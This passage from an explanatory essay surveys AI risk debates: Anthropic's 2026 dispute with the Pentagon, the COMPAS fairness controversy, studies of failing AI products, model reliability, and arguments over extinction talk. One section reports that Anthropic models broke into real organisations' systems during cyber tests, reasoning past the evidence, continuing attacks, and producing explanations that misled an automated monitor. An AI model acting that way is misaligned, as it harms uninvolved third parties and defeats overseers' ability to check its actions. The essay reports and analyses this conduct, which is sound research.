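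Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each limit. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". Governments can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and he argued that powerful AI could combine these records into a full picture of anyone's life. He wrote that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. But he added that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, an offer the Pentagon had not accepted.

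The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March. The letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower than his announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, interpreted it as allowing contractors to keep using Claude for work unrelated to their Pentagon contracts.

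### The Pentagon's position

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should have no say. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said the company had suggested in December 2025 that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

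The argument about who decides is strong, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management, and a commander cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. But it gives the Pentagon a reason to buy from another company, which Anthropic accepted it was free to do, and doesn't show that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

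Michael's case for the designation also described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's demand, because if officials could not tell what was inside the model, they had a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons, whoever supplied it. Such a model might even have fallen under the first of the bans proposed in Geneva. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model, and relied on its distrust of Anthropic.

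### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The laws define a supply chain risk differently, which partly explains why the courts disagreed.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
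| What the law covers | The risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Main reasoning | The government punished the company for its criticism, and had no evidence that it would sabotage Claude | The law requires no bad motive, and the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The Washington majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not use old versions forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because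 she thought the law covered deceptive, subversive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and becoming a national security threat.

The appeals court majority was worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both sides feared that Claude would fail in war, but Anthropic thought it might attack the wrong target and the Pentagon thought it might stop working. Neither ruling depended on whether Claude was fit to control a weapon.

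On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the case was still open in mid-November, and the designation that the Washington court had upheld remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

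### The reliability argument

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons closely resembles Sharkey's 2008 call for a ban until machines could obey the laws of war, and is also conditional. Sharkey later dropped his condition, whereas Amodei emphasised his own and offered to help meet it, which puts him closer to Arkin.

The argument is surprising from a company known for its fear of capable AI. In January 2026 Amodei had published an essay that, by the court's account, called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". That danger comes from weapons that work, because a totalitarian government could use an army that never refuses an order. The February statement did not give this reason for the weapons limit.

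"Reliable" can also mean more than accurate. According to the court order, language models may make mistaken judgements and may also produce responses that diverge from their developers' goals. A weapon could therefore be unreliable because it mistakes a farmer for a soldier, or because it pursues an aim its makers never intended. Better target recognition would fix only the first problem, and greater capability could make the second more dangerous. Amodei's public statement did not distinguish between them, so his argument may be less like Sharkey's than it sounds.

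### One moral limit and one technical limit

A supporter of a treaty could fairly complain that Anthropic gave a moral reason for limiting surveillance but a technical reason for limiting weapons. Improvements in Claude would only strengthen the case for the surveillance limit, while the weapons limit would lapse once the systems were good enough. Read literally, the statement covers people whom a machine might kill by mistake but offers little protection to those it correctly identifies as targets. It omits the dignity argument and the question of who would answer for the deaths. It also doesn't specify what error rate would count as reliable or who would decide when a system had reached it.

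The contrast is slightly less sharp in the rest of the record. Anthropic also gave the Pentagon a technical reason for the surveillance limit, writing in emails that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The February statement says autonomous weapons would need proper oversight because they cannot be relied on to show the critical judgement of trained troops.

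There is still a good case for the technical wording. Amodei seems to have meant it, since he wrote that fully autonomous weapons might be needed to defend democracies, and it would have been dishonest to raise a moral objection he did not hold. A developer also knows more than its customers about how its models fail, but has no special authority on the ethics of war. In a January email, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models and were "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. Technical wording can also persuade officials who don't care about arguments about dignity but worry about a weapon attacking American troops.

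Hegseth dismissed Anthropic's refusal as "corporate virtue-signaling" and Silicon Valley ideology, so the wording did not prevent a quarrel over values, if that was one of its aims.

A rule based on the failings of current software suits a contract better than a treaty. A company and its customer can revise a contract whenever a new model comes out, but governments expect a treaty to last for decades, and such a rule might not. However, a contract binds only the companies that sign it. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic.

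The Pentagon's preferred clause, "all lawful uses", permits anything the law does not forbid. Amodei made this point about surveillance, which he said was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. The same is true of autonomous weapons, which no treaty specifically prohibits. If the United States joined a treaty that banned machines from targeting people, the clause would no longer allow that use, regardless of what Anthropic or its competitors had agreed to.

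## Systems that fail people in ordinary use

By the time diplomats first met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, courts, employers, police forces and welfare offices were already using software to judge people. Critics said much the same about this software as Sharkey had said about armed robots. The best-known version of the complaint came in 2015 from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who said the problem with machines was that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world", not that they were getting too smart (University of Washington, 2015). In a fuller version from Melanie Mitchell's book on AI, reproduced in Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, he calls this "the real problem".

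The university's account limits the claim to the problem "at this stage", so it described the machines of 2015 and left open what later ones might do. Domingos and his colleague Dan Weld thought that fears of a machine takeover were greatly exaggerated, but also that computers might misinterpret people's instructions and that a machine with general intelligence would need safeguards if anyone ever built one.

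### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Most defendants answer a questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Eric Holder, then US attorney general, feared such scores might worsen "unwarranted and unjust disparities" and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, so the news organisation ProPublica ran its own study in 2016.

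ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them with public criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They had two years of records for 7,214 people, most of them black or white:

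| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a score of 5 or more | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a score below 5 | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a score of 5 or more, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been scored as higher risk. The score was also not very accurate overall. By ProPublica's count, it classified 65% of defendants correctly, while assuming that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for 55%. Only 20% of the people it predicted would commit violent crimes did so.

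In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, rejected the charge of racial bias. Its defence rests on the last row of the table. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for both races, if anything slightly higher for black defendants. Northpointe was comparing defendants with the same prediction, rather than those with the same outcome, as ProPublica had done.

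Both had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a score which passes Northpointe's test must fail ProPublica's whenever the two groups reoffend at different rates. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, known as the base rate. Let *m* be the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and *v* the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The score correctly flags *p*(1 − *m*) of the group, and for each person it flags correctly it flags (1 − *v*)/*v* people wrongly. Dividing the wrongly flagged by everyone who does not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

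*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If two groups reoffend at different rates, and the same share of the people a risk score flags in each group reoffend, then the score's false positive rate and miss rate cannot both be the same across the groups. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 people reoffend in one group and 400 of 1,000 in another. The score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend in the first group (40%) and 160 of the 600 in the second (27%).

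A better score would shrink this gap without closing it. If both 60% figures rose to 90%, the false positive rates would fall to 10% and 7%. Far fewer innocent people would be flagged, but those in the higher-rate group would still be one and a half times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. Only a score that never flagged anyone wrongly would avoid the conflict, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more. Chouldechova also calculated how the imbalance would affect sentences. If a high-risk label added a year, ProPublica's figures imply that black defendants who never reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who never reoffend.

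The base rates are open to doubt. ProPublica counted arrests, as Northpointe had in its own research, and arrests depend on the conduct of the police as well as the defendant. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a score could predict arrests perfectly and still exaggerate how dangerous black defendants are.

### Products that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argued that people often ask whether an AI product is fair before asking whether it works. They picked 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. In each case, the technology itself had failed and someone had reported harm.

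Some of the worst cases involved government agencies. In Michigan, a program called MiDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to find people who had taken English exams in place of visa applicants. The company classed 58% of some 58,000 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results but began cancelling visas. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%.

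Raji and colleagues sorted the failures into four types. The last column below goes beyond their paper and asks whether a more capable model would have helped:

| Type of failure | Example | Would a more capable model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Police forces predict crime from records that partly reflect where officers were already looking | No, because the missing information does not exist |
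| Engineering failure | Idaho set disabled people's benefits with a formula built on such bad data that its makers had discarded two-thirds of the records | Only if it noticed the bad data and officials listened |
| Failure after deployment | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches | Partly, since it could cope with worse photographs or reject them |
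| Communication failure | Amazon promoted facial recognition to police at a lower confidence setting than it later said they should use | No, because the fault lay in the selling |

"Too stupid" describes only some of these failures. When people in Idaho appealed, officials said they had no authority to question the formula, and a smarter formula would not have changed that. The people appealing needed a right to contest decisions, which Citron had called for in 2008.

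The paper argues more broadly that policymakers assume a product does what its seller promises, which it calls the "functionality assumption". Auditors of hiring software, for example, mostly check that the program selects people from protected groups at no less than 80% of the rate for others. They rarely check whether it can pick good employees, so a program that chose applicants at random would usually pass. Most ethics guidelines likewise discuss how to win public trust in AI, and few consider that it might not work.

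Raji and colleagues made the same criticism of existential risk researchers. They called the fear of losing control of a very intelligent machine "extremely premature", and wrote that if the danger is that AI will work too well, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all". They thought researchers with this fear were assuming that the industry could already make machines carry out any clearly stated objective.

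Part of this is now out of date, because the AI of 2026 works well enough to settle famous problems in mathematics. The point about objectives was doubtful even in 2022. Yudkowsky's "technical failure" is a product that does not do what its makers believe it does, which is very close to the paper's subject.

The paper's evidence is also more limited than its confident tone may suggest. A collection of failures shows that broken products reach the market and how they affect people, but not what proportion of products are broken. The practical argument is stronger. A regulator who wants to stop an unjust product may have to win a long argument about justice, but consumer protection law already forbids selling a product with false claims about what it does. Even so, the paper acknowledged that no American court had yet held a software maker liable for a defective product.

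### Size, cost and fluent text

Most of the failed products did one narrow job, whereas language models, programs that learn to predict text, can produce it on almost any subject. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether these models had become too big. BERT, a leading model of 2019, had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. By early 2021, the largest model had about 1.6 trillion.

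Part of the objection was to the carbon emitted in training. An earlier study estimated that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The search made this figure unusually high. Training BERT once, without such a search, took about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by 2100, to bear the environmental harm from English models when nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi, their language.

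"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that a huge collection of text from the internet is not a fair sample of what people think. The developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gathered its training text by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were under 30. The developers of another collection discarded every page that contained any of about 400 words, mostly related to sex, and so probably lost many pages written by and for gay and transgender people. A model trained on such text will repeat its prejudices, and if people publish what the model writes, later models will learn those prejudices too. The paper recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could afford to document.

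"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns against misplaced trust in fluent text. It uses "stochastic parrot" to describe a language model that strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to their meaning. Readers supply the meaning because they are used to fluent sentences coming from a person who means something and is accountable for it. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them"; somebody might have checked the translation if it had been garbled.

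This example does not fit neatly under stupidity, because the software's skill at writing Hebrew made its bad translation more dangerous. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also describes harms from models that do what their users want. It cites researchers who got GPT-3 to write as a conspiracy theorist, and warns that extremists could fill recruitment forums with such text. It also notes that larger models are more susceptible to attacks that extract personal information from their training data. The paper's best-known claim, that no understanding takes place inside a language model, has the same weakness as Bishop's use of the Chinese Room, since it does not limit what the model can do. But the paper's objections about cost, documentation and misuse do not depend on that claim, and its authors repeated several of them in their response to the 2023 call for a pause.

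### Harm from systems that work

Near-term harm advocates have always objected to surveillance and the control of workers as well as to errors, and in these areas a system that works can do more harm than one that fails. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software matched him to somebody else. More accurate software would have spared him, but it would also have been more useful for identifying protesters.

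Suppose a warehouse uses software to time every pause its staff take, and dismisses the slowest tenth each month. A worker can appeal and may win if the timings are wrong, but an appeal against accurate timings fails, and somebody still loses their job every month for being slower than their colleagues. The workers' real objection is to the rule, or to being watched so closely. A more accurate timer would only make the rule easier to enforce, so they would need a limit on what the employer may measure or do.

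Raji and colleagues allowed that some of these threats were credible but were impatient with them. They agreed with two legal scholars that the EU's early concern with manipulative systems and social scoring bordered "on the fantastical". By 2026, AI surveillance, at least, was a real threat. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists surveillance among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company had disrupted on its own service since December 2025.

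### Whether better models end the problem

For ordinary software, Rosert and Sauer's warning about arguments that expire has partly come true, because current models are far more accurate than the products of 2012 to 2021. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how dependable the models are on tasks people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote four versions of each of 136 questions and asked each of 18 models every version six times.

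The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure the same five averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 7 percentage points behind Astra on a single try but 29 points behind on 16 in a row.

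The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these figures reflect weak spots rather than everyday accuracy. Volunteers with pen and paper answered 91% of the original questions correctly on one try, fewer than the best models did. Arkin wanted armies to compare robots with soldiers, and an agency deciding whether to use such a model should likewise compare it with its current clerks, who may make more mistakes.

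Small error rates matter most when a task has many steps. If a model has to complete 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and a failure at one step makes failure at the others neither more nor less likely, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So a third of the jobs would contain a mistake. To finish 98% of jobs without a mistake, the model could fail at only about one step in 1,000.

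Real errors are less evenly spread than this. The five best models averaged about 97% on a single try. If their errors had been independent, they would have given 16 correct answers in a row about 60% of the time, but they did so 86% of the time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time. The 67% figure is therefore too pessimistic for most jobs and far too optimistic for a job that includes a step the model always gets wrong.

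Errors that repeat are also harder to correct. If a benefits program always misreads one unusual kind of payslip, a claimant who has one gains nothing by applying again. A second program might not help either, because models from different companies often failed on the same version of a question. In one set, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong but had few problems with the other three. A human supervisor can't easily guess which answers to check. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on arithmetic and logic, and the models did the reverse, so a supervisor who double-checks whatever seems difficult will often check the wrong things.

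Better models will wrong fewer people per decision, but not necessarily fewer in total. An agency that halves its error rate and then automates three times as many decisions will make 50% more mistakes than before. Better models also will not fix failures that occur because the data do not exist or because nobody has the authority to overrule the machine.

### Skilled models that misjudged where they were

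In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time and were skilled enough to get into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

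In July the company had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models apparently believed their targets were part of the simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that account and identified two faults in the models' conduct. One was "biased reasoning", in which a model interpreted evidence about its surroundings in whatever way let it continue. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

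The models went wrong in different ways. One recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that it had permission to attack. Another concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. In the case that worried Anthropic most, the model kept saying that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers edited the record to make this less plausible, the model acknowledged more readily that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

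Domingos could have used these incidents as an example, because people gave a machine a job that depended on knowing where it was, and it either did not know or did not act on what it knew. Raji and colleagues would recognise the missing safety feature, since a properly isolated test would have prevented all four break-ins. But a less skilled model that made the same misjudgement would have done no damage, and Omohundro had expected break-ins from capable systems. His other predictions fared less well here, as Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

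It is therefore hard to say whether a more capable model would have been safer. "Capability" covers both skill at breaking into computers, which would have made the incidents worse, and good judgement, which would have prevented them, and the two need not improve together. The answer also depends on whether the most worrying model was mistaken or was making excuses. If it was mistaken, better perception might fix the fault. If it half knew that its targets were real, the problem was what it was willing to do, and a more capable model might simply produce better excuses. Anthropic's study of the model's internal workings gave only weak evidence that it half knew. But the model's explanations were good enough to mislead an automated monitor, which flagged about 1% of its actions when it read the model's reasoning and about half of them once researchers had removed the reasoning.

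When Anthropic recreated that case, newer models took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for the original model. The company thinks changes in training probably explain the improvement. This suggests that developers can improve a model's judgement without reducing its skill. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the test cannot show how they would behave if they mistook a real setting for a simulated one.

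## The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Near-term harm advocates criticize existential risk researchers as well as faulty software. They argue that talk of extinction takes attention, money or political will away from people AI is already harming. An industry executive was one of the first prominent people to make this distraction argument.

In January 2015, Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told a conference in San Francisco that talk of an apocalyptic superintelligence was a distraction from "serious issues". *AI Won't End the World, But It Might Take Your Job* (McMillan, 2015) reports that he mostly meant jobs. Farm work had taken about 200 years to shrink from 90% of the American economy to about 2%, but self-driving vehicles might put three million truck drivers out of work in a matter of years. Researchers who had just attended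 a private meeting on AI in Puerto Rico also told McMillan that the long-term questions were getting all the press.

A month later, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared working on the threat of evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day be dying of pollution there, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He argued that human-level AI needed new ideas, because translation software had processed more English and Chinese than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people did. By December he was using overpopulation on Alpha Centauri as his comparison instead, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015).

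The evidence about translation is out of date, since language models now translate well between the two languages. Ng's comparison to overcrowding on Mars was also doubtful from the start. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a discussion of "unfriendly AI" on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Ng had chosen a problem that would be absurd to work on until several other things had happened. Companies were trying to build AGI, while nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell instead compared the situation to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

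### Crawford and Etzioni

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, gave the argument the form that near-term harm advocates still use. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (The New York Times, 2016), she wrote that warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called the "hand-wringing" a distraction from the discrimination that engineers were building into software. She added that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator", and that people who already faced bias had more immediate threats.

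This may explain why only some people worry about superintelligence, but it does not show whether they are right. It is more persuasive as a complaint about who chooses which dangers get studied.

Oren Etzioni attacked the fear of superintelligence itself in an article that September. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the survey results he relied on. Of the 80 experts who replied, none expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive. Etzioni took "more than 25 years" to mean beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

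Russell had answered "more than 25 years" himself, and he did not agree that this made him unworried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked about one in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also accused Etzioni of distraction, writing that his article "distracts the reader from the core argument" of Bostrom's book. They were right about Etzioni's survey, because an expert can expect a disaster in 30 years and still want people to prepare for it.

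Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump. *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises the developments that he later said would change his mind. They include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and success on limited language tests, such as working out what "it" means in Selman's sentence about the Styrofoam ball. Language models have since passed tests of that kind.

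### The pause letter and its unwilling witnesses

The quarrel reached a much larger audience in March 2023. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Russell and another leading AI researcher, Yoshua Bengio. In it, the staff asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and automate fulfilling jobs, and also whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might replace them.

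The letter opens by claiming that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". A footnote lists a dozen works in alphabetical order, starting with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper that criticised ever larger language models.

Four of that paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply on 31 March. Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, reported that they called the letter's hypothetical risks "the focus of a dangerous ideology called longtermism", the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks. They accused longtermism of ignoring "the actual harms" of AI already in use, including the exploitation of workers and the theft of data. They also objected that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates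 what the systems can do, which leads people to trust them uncritically and to blame the machine instead of its makers.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing someone "just means we claim they’re endorsing that sentence", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. This was a poor defence, because the four rejected that very sentence. Their paper had described serious risks to society, but from software they thought understood nothing. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work appears in the same footnote, agreed with some of the letter but disliked its use of her research. She had argued that existing AI could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war, and said it "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make those dangers worse.

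The reply was too confident that powerful systems were imaginary, as AI's results in mathematics in 2026 show. Its demand that companies answer for what they build does not depend on that claim, and may matter more as the systems become more capable.

### Demand by demand

The two sides wanted many of the same rules:

| Subject | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Six months for systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Not among its demands |
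| Watermarking and provenance | Systems to tell real media from synthetic and to trace leaked models | Agreed, and people should always know when media is synthetic |
| Auditing and disclosure | Outside experts audit safety protocols, and governments support auditing and certification | Companies document and disclose their training data and model designs |
| Liability | Liability for harm that AI causes | Builders answer for what their products generate |
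| Regulation | New authorities for AI, which track powerful systems and large pools of computing power | Rules that protect people's rights and interests |
| Work and power | Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | An end to exploitative labour practices and to companies' concentration of power |
| Research | Public money for technical safety research | Not among its demands |

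The four critics acknowledged some of this overlap. They had recommended watermarking and provenance in their own paper, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such proposals in the letter.

The row on work and power shows a real disagreement. The institute wanted society to prepare for disruption "that AI will cause", as if it were bound to happen. The critics wrote that the race to build larger systems was "not a preordained path" but a series of decisions companies made for profit, and they wanted the law to change those decisions. The two sides' rules would also reach different companies. A small firm that sold faulty software to a benefits office would use too little computing power to fall under the institute's tracking system, though the liability that both sides wanted could still apply.

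The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), published on the same day as the reply, denied that the institute was unconcerned about present harms. The institute listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among them, and said it had supported the EU's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI products. Margaret Mitchell doubted that the institute's priorities were right, telling Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

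Many of the letter's early supporters were not chiefly worried about extinction either. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of them and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Most did not foresee the apocalypse described in parts of the letter, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and people's unhealthy attachment to chatbots, and signed mainly to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Those who replied may not be typical, but their answers show that signing the letter was weak evidence of longtermism.

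### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in California, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and others signed it. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

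Supporters liked the statement's brevity. One wrote in *Statement on AI extinction*, a forum discussion, that such a simple text made it easier to build a broad coalition than the pause letter had. But the statement required nothing of the companies whose leaders signed it. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, suggested that people with billions of dollars at stake might be trying to persuade officials that they could regulate themselves.

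Nature responded the next month with an editorial telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The editors called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive and wanted serious discussion of actual risks.

### Whether the public cares less about present harms

People who call extinction talk a distraction may mean that it makes the public care less about present harms, takes money from work on them, uses up lawmakers' time, or helps AI companies. Any of these could be true without the others.

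The best evidence on this charge is about public concern. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They showed some participants five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

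The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms as less serious. The average ratings of immediate harms changed as follows:

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
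| AI's capability to cause the harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of the harms within ten years, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the +0.18 is clearly more than chance after correction for multiple comparisons. The fall of 0.42 fits the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted *P* = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). It also did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and had every participant rate every statement. The extinction headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely.

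This is good evidence that a handful of extinction headlines does not make people much less worried about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas an editor with room for one story has to choose. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the extinction group shows the effect of reading extinction headlines, but not the effect of reading them instead of a story about wrongful arrests. The participants were also members of the public, not the funders, journalists and legislators whom critics mostly have in mind. Hoes was suitably careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

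Talk of extinction may not hold public attention well enough to distract from present harm. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. They report that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, even campaigners who cared only about extinction would have a reason to talk about nearer harms.

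### Money and lawmakers' time

Much less is known about whether talk of extinction has diverted money from work on present harms. Crawford was right that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars, and Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. To show that these donations took money from work on present harms, a critic would need to know what the donors would otherwise have done with the money.

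An invented example shows why shares of funding can mislead. Suppose donors give $8 million one year for work on present harms and $2 million for work on extinction, and the next year $12 million and $18 million. The share for present harms has fallen from 80% to 40%, but the amount has risen by half. Work on present harms has lost nothing if the donors who gave the extra $16 million for extinction cared only about extinction, but it has lost up to $16 million if they would otherwise have funded research on bias.

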